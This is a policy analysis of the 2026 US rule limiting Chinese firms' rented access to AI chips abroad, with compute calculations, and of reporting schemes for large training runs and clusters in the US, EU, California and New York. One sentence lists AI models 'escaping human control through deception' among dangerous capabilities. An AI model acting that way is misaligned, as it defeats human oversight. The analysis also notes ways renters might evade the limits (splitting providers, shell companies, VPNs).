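Linked data centres count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites whose networks let them work together, sharing hardware, spreading jobs among themselves and keeping copies of the same data. Without this rule, a cloud company could stay below the limit at each site by putting 500 chips for the same customer in each of several buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

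A change of use can also trigger the licence requirement. Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 2,000 B200s to rent to Japanese businesses. Nobody involved expects Chinese customers, so the purchase needs no licence. A year later, a Chinese games company asks to rent 500 of the chips, which have a combined TPP of about 18 million. The Japanese company now needs an American licence before it agrees, even if it had no part in the original export. The requirement applies even though the chips stay where they are, because the export regulations count a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer within a foreign country.

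The *de minimis* rule usually exempts a product made abroad from American export controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use. In that case, an American chip is still controlled after it is built into a foreign server.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not see the same security threat in them. The exemption helps large Chinese internet companies but is of little use to a start-up training a language model. Applying it also requires someone to know how the chips are being used, since the same hardware can switch from recommending videos to training a model within a day. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor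 customers' workloads.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial that the 2023 policy set for selling the most powerful chips to the same companies. On paper, a Chinese developer has a better chance of renting a large cluster of B300s than of buying a single one. The practical advantage depends on how often BIS approves applications, and the rule is too new for there to be a record.

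### How much compute fits under the limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by this gives 758.3, so a data centre can provide up to 758 H100s to a restricted customer without a licence. If training achieves 40% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

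Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. The calculations below use Nvidia's peak rate of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for both the B200 and B300.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | 16-bit operations in 90 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B300 | About 56,000 | 214 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

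Nvidia sells the B300 generation in racks of 72 chips. Two racks stay within the limit, and a third takes the total to about 12.1 million TPP, just over it. The B300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, so a customer that trains with 16-bit numbers gets about a third less work from the largest permitted B300 cluster than from the largest permitted H100 cluster.

A total of 2.3 × 10^24 operations is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-4, and a developer working at the limit would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. But it is enough to build something useful. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion weights active at any one time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A renter with 758 H100s could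 perform that many in a little over four months, although it would also need compute for the experiments that come before a final training run.

The limit is therefore high enough for university groups and young start-ups, but a growing Chinese start-up will reach it well before it can compete with the largest developers. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the limit if each has the B200's rating, and Tencent's 15,000 are 45 times. TPP also measures speed rather than total work, so 1,000 H100s rented for a weekend appear to count as a significant volume of compute, while 700 rented for five years do not. The rule also isn't specific to training. BIS says it wants to control compute for "training or running" advanced models, so a start-up with a popular product could exceed the limit just by answering its users' questions.

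BIS's introduction to the rule does not make clear whether the 12 million limit applies to each customer or to all restricted customers of a data centre together. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, ten Chinese start-ups can each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre without a licence. If it applies to all of them together, they cannot, and the provider has a reason to save the capacity it can rent out without a licence for the customer that pays most. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how compute is added up as key subjects for public comments.

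Renters can also try to split their work among providers. The rule adds together linked data centres, but a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. Training one model across all three would be slow because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances, but running three separate experiments or serving users in three regions would be easy. Tan adds that shell companies can hide a customer's owner and virtual private networks can hide its location, so a provider may not realise that it is serving a restricted company.

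### Existing services and the dispute over BIS's authority

A data centre that was already providing more than the limit to restricted customers before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues to exceed the limit without one, it will "face future export restrictions". For a provider in the middle of a seven-year contract, that is very little time to apply, wait for a decision and, if necessary, find other customers.

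The threat of *future* restrictions points to a legal difficulty with existing deployments. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, continuing to do so involves no new export and, arguably, no change of use. It is therefore unclear which transaction would need the licence. BIS can still make the operator's next purchase of chips difficult, and few operators could accept that. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

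It is also unclear whether BIS can limit cloud services without a new law. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls, because companies from embargoed countries already needed a licence to receive the chips, and now a data centre needs one to give them large-scale use of the same chips. The rule does not formally declare a rental to be an export, and Wiley Rein concludes that it materially narrows the old cloud opinions without entirely overturning them. Opponents can cite the House's two votes to give BIS power over remote access as evidence that BIS lacks it. That evidence is limited, because the bill would also cover rentals inside the United States, which the November rule does not seem to reach. BIS's legal case is strongest for new chip sales and weakest for chips that were already abroad.

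A court may never settle the matter, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the ordinary statute under which courts review agency decisions. A company would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department also relied on the Act to put the rule into force without prior notice and comment. The more practical option is to submit comments by 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services.

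The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Providers with questions about linked data centres or the 12 million limit will have to ask BIS, which did not draft the text.

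### The case for limits and the case against

Supporters argue that it makes little sense to forbid a company to buy a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the American controls. One counterargument is that a renter has less control than an owner, because it cannot put a rented chip into a weapon and the provider can cut off its access. Those limits matter for some military uses, but a few months of access is enough to train a model, and the developer keeps the weights after the rental ends.

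Supporters also argue that if Chinese developers can use American chips to match American models sooner and more cheaply, they may take customers from the companies that spent billions developing those models. Nvidia argues instead that access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. Alibaba and ByteDance trained on rented Nvidia chips while Beijing was pressing companies to adopt Chinese ones, so renting kept them using American hardware, but it is harder to tell whether it made them dependent on it.

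Some opponents doubt that individual rentals are large enough to worry about. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune (adjust) an existing leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This overstates the shortfall. At 40% of the B200's peak speed, 2,300 chips would match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 in under four months, though they would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations. Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach 10^26 in about three months. The argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for a start-up like INF Tech but hardly at all for Tencent, even though both exceed the same limit.

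A more serious objection is that if limits push Chinese companies onto Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, the US government will lose a way to learn about what they are building. While they rent from American providers, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from those providers about foreigners abroad. Providers are also technically able to monitor workloads, even if they say they do not. But Chinese developers seem to have chosen third countries partly to avoid American surveillance, so Washington may have seen little of their most important work anyway.

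The November rule restricts rentals in foreign data centres, where the United States has less visibility, and appears to leave rentals inside the United States alone. Before the rule came out, Tan warned that limiting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to consider American data centres instead. That might help intelligence agencies, but it leaves a large gap in any effort to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models.

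Opponents of a rental limit argue that Washington can use it as leverage only once and should save it for a crisis, when it could quickly reduce China's AI capacity. They say that imposing the limit early gains little and gives Beijing another reason to build its own chips. Supporters reply that unrestricted rentals were already weakening Washington's leverage, because a company that can rent the best chips has less need of a licence to buy slightly worse ones. Case-by-case licensing partly answers the opponents' objection, since BIS can loosen or tighten its decisions without a new rule. But this kind of leverage depends on keeping applicants uncertain, which hurts a start-up deciding where to train its next model more than a company with its own data centres.

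Retaliation is the most immediate risk. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need. On 17 November 2026, a day after the remote access rule became public, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Supporters of the rule can answer that China was also reacting to heavy American tariffs in 2025, and that fear of retaliation would count against every other chip control as well, but the magnets would still be hard to replace.

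Host countries also object that the rule extends American authority over data centres on their soil and may cost them customers. It could lead some operators to choose Chinese chips to avoid American conditions, though this is unlikely on a large scale in the short term because China has too few AI chips to export. Enforcement is a more pressing problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by policing chip shipments. Most of the checking will therefore fall to the cloud providers, who have to pay for it and may find it cheaper to turn Chinese customers away, including those far below the limit.

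Tan proposed strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, identity audits for customers whose rentals passed a compute threshold, and licensing only for clusters large enough to train leading models. BIS set its licence requirement much lower, at 758 H100s, so it covers developers whose training runs would be about a fortieth of the size at which the 2023 executive order required reporting.

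## How does reporting of large clusters and training runs work?

The United States nearly adopted a permanent system for reporting large training runs and clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for one, BIS ran a first mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a standing rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. The proposal is still the most detailed American plan for reporting compute. The main laws that apply today, in the European Union and California, cover models but not clusters.

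### The order, the survey and the proposed rule

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set temporary thresholds for both and required the department to keep them up to date.

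The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

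The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS regularly uses this power for industry surveys, including a recent one on semiconductors, as the law firm Steptoe (2024) notes. To bring AI under the Act, BIS argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and security software would need the most capable models. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies could build them, and whether the models would be reliable and hard to attack. BIS also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models.

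The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected that the order stretched the Act beyond its purpose. Earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, not to regulate a technology. This objection is weaker against a reporting duty than it would be against a power to approve models, because the Act expressly lets the government collect information for industry studies. Steptoe points out that the proposed rule would only have let BIS gather data, not order safety measures. Still, asking how a company tests its model for help with biological weapons goes well beyond asking how many chips a factory can make. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the objection.

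BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. An article on the site of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2024) says the aim was advance warning, after ChatGPT had surprised many people in Washington. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share safety test results and report the clusters able to train them.

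The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described this survey as a pilot. A survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about. Under the proposed rule, each company would have had to determine whether it had passed a threshold and then report to the government. That would have helped officials find unfamiliar developers, but every company near a threshold would have had to understand the rule.

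### The proposed procedure

The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and individuals in the United States. BIS said that universities and research centres could count as companies. Foreign branches of American organisations would also have had to report, but Steptoe noticed that the proposal did not mention subsidiaries. Subsidiaries incorporated in the United States would have been covered as American organisations, but an American company might have used one incorporated abroad to train a large model without reporting it.

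Two activities would have triggered a report:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines

The proposal counted multiplications and additions separately, as the export rules do. The order had also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

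A company engaged in either activity, or planning it within six months, would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly date: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. Steptoe thinks this first notice could be fairly general. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. If BIS told the company that its answers were incomplete, it would have had 14 days to correct them. It would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, unless BIS granted an extension.

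Suppose a company planned to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September. Its April notice, which looked ahead to 15 October, would have had to include the run. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, three months before training began. Officials would have had time to ask about security before training produced finished weights that could be stolen.

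BIS could have asked about other matters too, but its questions had to address four topics:

- current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital security of the training process
- who owns and who holds the model's weights, and how they protect them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the developer has done in response
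- other information about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

All four topics are about models, even though a company might have had to report solely because it had bought a cluster. A cloud provider that trained no models would have had little to report on red-teaming. The order also required companies to report the location and computing power of each cluster, but this is not a separate topic, so BIS would presumably have asked about it under the last heading or in its instructions.

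A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this by email for seven quarters in a row, or almost two years, before it could stop, even if it had done only one large training run. These emails would have let officials notice if a known developer resumed large-scale training, with little work for the developer.

### Confidentiality and penalties

The answers would have contained some of the industry's most valuable secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) survey regulations make all responses confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose them unless the head of BIS decides that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store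 it. The confidentiality rules address leaks by officials, but a single file on how each leading developer guards its weights would also attract foreign spies.

A company that ignores a survey faces a subpoena and then a court order. Wilful refusal carries the same maximum penalty as a leak. The $10,000 fine is tiny compared with the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, so the prison term would have been the main deterrent. Under the regulations, a company also can't withhold an answer because of a private confidentiality agreement, which matters to cloud providers that promise their customers secrecy. BIS may exempt a business that is less than a year old. This helps ordinary start-ups, but a well-funded new AI company can assemble a very large cluster in its first year.

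### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The threshold of 10^20 operations per second looks precise, but the number of chips it allows depends on how one counts an operation. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the threshold is:

10^20 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The same chip can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 H100s are enough at that bit length. Like the export rules, the proposal excluded the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise, but it did not specify a bit length. It required only that the operations be "for AI training", on either integers or floating-point numbers (numbers with a movable decimal point). Developers train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of the work on V3, so the smaller count is at least as defensible as the larger one.

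The uncertainty is greater for newer chips, which can also work with 4-bit numbers.

| Chip | Chips needed at 16-bit | At 8-bit | At 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | Not available |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| B300 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 7,100 |

An owner of 10,000 B300s would therefore be far below the threshold on one reading and above it on another. The owner could argue that 4-bit arithmetic is mainly for inference and so doesn't count, but would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on this. BIS could have avoided most of the problem by naming a bit length or by using TPP, which for an H100 is about the same at 16 bits as at 8.

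The networking test distinguishes a cluster from a collection of unconnected computers. The machines must be "transitively connected", meaning that fast links join any two of them, either directly or through other machines. The executive order had set the minimum speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS proposed raising the minimum to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the single-site condition.

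The first change would have exempted some older clusters if BIS meant the speed of each link, because Nvidia's standard A100-generation servers used 200-gigabit network cards, while H100 servers use 400-gigabit ones. The second change would have made some other clusters newly reportable. For example, a company with 80,000 H100s in each of two buildings had nothing to report under the order, because neither building reaches 10^20 when counted at 16-bit speed. Under the proposal, the two buildings would have formed one reportable cluster if the link between them was fast enough.

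The two thresholds fit together. If a cluster performs 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical peak and training achieves 40% of that, it takes this long to reach 10^26 operations:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

A reportable cluster can therefore complete a reportable training run in about a month. A cluster a quarter of the size can do the same run in under four months. Its owner would not have had to report the hardware, but the developer would still have had to report the run.

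Such a cluster is also fast enough for a developer to plan and finish a training run between quarterly notices. A developer that decided on a run in late April could have started it in May and finished before its July notice was due. The requirement to report plans for the next six months helps only if the company already has a plan when it files, and larger clusters shorten the time between deciding on a run and finishing the model.

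### Why the rental limit is so much lower

The old reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP at 16-bit precision, about 133 times the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP on rentals to Chinese companies. At 8-bit precision, it is about 67 times the limit.

The reporting threshold is higher than the rental limit because reporting is meant to give the government warning, while the rental limit is meant to deny access. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set the reporting threshold at about 700 H100s, it would have had to search for the important notices among many from ordinary companies. BIS issued the rental limit to protect the ban on buying chips. A high limit would defeat that purpose, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy a single H100 could rent 100,000 of them without a licence.

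A restriction burdens a harmless developer more than a reporting requirement does, but BIS does not apply the restriction to fewer companies. In effect, BIS has accepted more harm to small Chinese customers in return for a tighter ban.

### Reporting a model and reporting a cluster

Developers and cluster owners report different information. Only the developer knows what it is training, how it tests the model and where the weights are. The cluster's owner knows where the chips are and how fast they run, but a cloud company may not know what its customers do with them. Under the BIS proposal, a developer that rents all its compute would have reported only its training runs, and its cloud provider would have reported only the cluster.

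Collecting reports on both clusters and training runs lets officials check one against the other. If a cloud company reports a new cluster of 100,000 H100s and no developer reports a large run in the following year, officials can ask who is using it. Cluster reports are also easier to verify from outside, and they cover inference as well as training. But officials can learn little about danger from them, because a cluster serving a shopping site can be as large as one training a leading model.

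The executive order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposed regulation covered acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule began might therefore have had nothing to report. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that the agency expected these owners to report anyway.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The proposed rule would have added section 702.7 to the regulations on industry surveys, but in July 2026 those regulations still ended at section 702.6, according to *Title 15* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal rules.

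The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI, but BIS still has a general power to survey industries under the Defense Production Act. It could in principle send AI developers another questionnaire without a new AI law. However, the Act needs regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of it, including the power to demand information. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration was still planning in October to use the Act to raise fuel production, which suggests it remains available.

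### The duties that apply now

The EU's AI Act has the clearest notification duty tied to compute. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble says developers can know this before training ends because they reserve compute well in advance. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

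A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The BIS proposal provided for neither exception. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whereas a company that reported to BIS would only have had to answer questions.

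The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. At 40% of peak speed, about 3,250 H100s reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, compared with about 32,500 for 10^26. The Act counts all training that builds the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The BIS proposal also included fine-tuning in its definition of training, but it applied the threshold to a "training run" without saying whether separate stages counted as one. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would pass 10^26 only if the two stages count as one run.

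California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

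SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers have duties, but it does not require a developer to announce a large training run before starting it. The state may first hear of a model when the developer releases it. A partial exception is that the largest developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal something about an unreleased model, but only after it exists.

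New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue limit and threshold of 10^26 operations, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law firm Pillsbury describes both states' requirements as covering governance, transparency and incident reporting. Neither state requires companies to register large clusters.

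| Scheme | Position on 5 December 2026 | Compute threshold | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | Not in force | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Plans up to six months ahead, then answers to questions |
| EU AI Act | In force | Model above 10^25 operations | That the model has passed or will pass the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Model above 10^26 operations | Serious incidents, plus risk summaries from the largest developers |
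| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Model above 10^26 operations | Serious incidents |

### Federal plans in 2026

Federal law does not currently appear to require anyone to report a training run or cluster because of its size. The Trump administration has concentrated on finished models instead. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", with a 30-day window before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. Classified tests determine which models are covered. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says these tests measure advanced cyber capabilities.

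Test scores reflect what worries officials more closely than a count of operations does, but developers cannot predict how a future model will score on tests they are not allowed to see. Jenner & Block advises companies to consider asking the government whether their models are likely to qualify, which is easier for a company with a Washington office than for a small laboratory.

Several bills in Congress would replace the voluntary arrangement with legal duties. One, introduced in the House on 25 June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The law firm Haug Partners says the draft Great American AI Act would make the largest developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, publish plans for catastrophic risks before releasing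 new models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

The most ambitious proposals are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The regulator would need to find models in time to have them evaluated, and advance notice of large training runs is one way to do that.

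A separate bill would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, 50 megawatts is enough for roughly 36,000 of them, so the bill would cover sites well below the old cluster threshold. Officials would learn that a site existed and something about its size, but not what its customers were training.

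## Who falls under the reporting thresholds, and what does reporting cost?

In the Federal Register in September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed reporting rule's thresholds for training runs or clusters. It called all of them "well-resourced technology companies" and estimated that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. The rule never took effect, so nobody could test these estimates against experience. They are still a useful starting point because BIS published them with a detailed legal text.

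### What BIS certified about small businesses

Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an American agency that proposes a rule generally has to analyse its effect on small businesses, non-profits and local governments. The agency must describe the small entities affected, estimate their number where it can, set out the work the rule would create for them and consider cheaper alternatives. It can skip the analysis by certifying that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities. The Commerce Department's chief counsel for regulation certified this for the reporting rule, so BIS prepared no analysis.

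The certification was only a prediction. The proposed text did not exempt small developers, so a small company that passed a threshold would have had the same duties as OpenAI. BIS reasoned that small entities rarely have the vast computing power needed to pass a threshold, and that the threshold for training runs was higher than the amount of computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It accepted that more companies would pass the thresholds over time. It expected the government to update the thresholds, which might limit the increase, but did not commit to a schedule.

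BIS's definition of a small business fits AI start-ups poorly. It sets a maximum of $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. A start-up can spend hundreds of millions of its investors' dollars before it earns much, so it could be small by revenue and still carry out a reportable training run. The definition is surprisingly broad for non-profits. It covers any that is independently owned and not dominant in its field, which seems to include a private university with an endowment of billions. BIS was probably still right about 2024, when hardly anyone could train a model with 10^26 operations, but a full analysis would have considered such cases.

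### What a report would cost

If 15 companies share the 5,000 hours, each spends 333 hours on average. This is the lowest average that fits BIS's figures, because the same total divided among five companies would be 1,000 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) incorrectly described 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected from each company.

BIS did not put a price on the hours. Suppose an hour costs $150, including overheads, for a mixture of engineers, managers and lawyers:

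333 × $150 ≈ $50,000 a year for each company

For comparison, suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and training achieves 40% of its peak speed. A run at the threshold would then cost:

10^26 / (0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million H100-hours

70 million × $2 = $140 million

The rental price is an assumption, but the result is the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying it cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, a run of 10^26 operations at the same cost per operation would cost about $83 million.

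On these assumptions, a year of reporting costs about 0.04% as much as renting the chips for one run at the threshold. Even if each company needed ten times as many hours and each hour cost twice as much, reporting would cost $1 million, or 0.7% of the rental cost. For reporting at 10^26 operations, this supports Belfield's expectation that compliance would take only a small fraction of a leading developer's spending.

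The picture changes at lower thresholds, because the work of answering questions does not shrink in proportion to the training run.

| Size of run (operations) | Rental cost | A $50,000 report as a share | A $1 million report as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 0.4% | 7% |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 36% | More than 700% |

The 10^23 operations in the last row was the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A university laboratory or a biotechnology start-up can afford a $140,000 run. BIS planned to survey the developers of these models separately, so its estimates of 15 companies and 5,000 hours left them out. Their questionnaire might have been much shorter, but BIS's certification about small entities did not cover the small developers most likely to have to report.

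Some of them would also have struggled to tell whether they were covered. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI safety, points out that "primarily" biological data is ambiguous. If it means more than half, a model with 60% biological data is covered and one with 40% is not, even if the second was trained on twice as much data overall and therefore more biological data.

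### What the estimate leaves out

The 333 hours cover only the work of reporting. BIS could not have ordered companies to improve security or run more tests, but few would want to tell it that they had done little of either. The largest developers already pay for both, but a start-up might have had to hire security staff and outside testers before it could give respectable answers. This could easily have cost more than the report itself. Some of that spending would also have benefited the start-up, since better security helps protect its model weights, which are its main asset, from theft.

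Companies also pay for legal review, which begins before they know whether they have to report. A developer planning a run just below the threshold would have needed advice on whether later fine-tuning counted towards it. If the lawyers concluded that it did not, the company would still have had to pay them, even though it would have filed nothing and would not have been among BIS's 15. Owners of several thousand new chips, including cloud companies much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, would have needed similar advice because the proposal did not specify a bit length.

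### The dispute over quarterly reports

Industry groups mostly accepted that BIS could collect the information but objected to the amount of work. The Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and reported that the 333-hour estimate was too low. It said a company would have to involve its computing infrastructure, model development, testing, customer demand forecasting and legal teams. This is plausible, since four quarterly reports in 333 hours leaves about 83 hours for each report, or roughly two working days for each of the five teams.

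CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, wrote that BIS's estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also thought it too low and warned that quarterly reports could be especially burdensome for emerging start-ups. None of the three groups offered its own number of hours. Their members stood to benefit from a lighter rule, so their comments are better evidence that the estimate was too low than of how large the error was.

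All three wanted to report less often. The Chamber asked for one report a year, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. Annual reports would have defeated much of the rule's purpose, because a cluster at the reporting threshold can finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A developer could have planned, trained and released a model between two reports.

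The groups had a stronger case when they asked what a company had to do about a cluster it had already reported. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said that a company with no changes since its last report could send "a simple notification to that effect", but the proposed regulation itself provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activities at all. A company still training the same large model would have had to rely on the introduction. CCIA asked BIS to let such companies confirm that they were continuing, which BIS seems to have intended. This change would have saved work without delaying any new information.

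CCIA also found the definition of "training run" unclear and wanted a list of activities that did not count. BIS had defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. But reporting depended on the size of the run a company itself conducted, so an ordinary start-up that used, say, 10^22 operations to fine-tune someone else's model would have had nothing to report, even if the model had taken 10^26 to build.

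Encode Justice supported the proposal as a "narrow, non-burdensome" way to inform the government without covering small entities. The group that would have had to report was small, which supports calling the proposal narrow. Only the thresholds kept small entities out, because the text did not exempt small companies. Encode Justice wanted BIS to revise the thresholds twice a year, because better measures of risk would probably emerge and future models might match the best of 2024 with a fraction of the compute.

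It also recommended letting BIS ask questions outside the quarterly schedule, especially within two weeks of a large training run and in the two weeks before a release. It cited reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model before release. Under the quarterly schedule alone, BIS might not have heard about such a case for two and a half months. Extra questions at those times would make the warning more useful, but they would come when a small team is busiest.

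### Open-source projects, universities and early plans

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked what would happen to an American programmer who contributes to an open-source AI project in their spare time if the project later passed the reporting threshold. The programmer might not know who started the project and would have no control over its plans.

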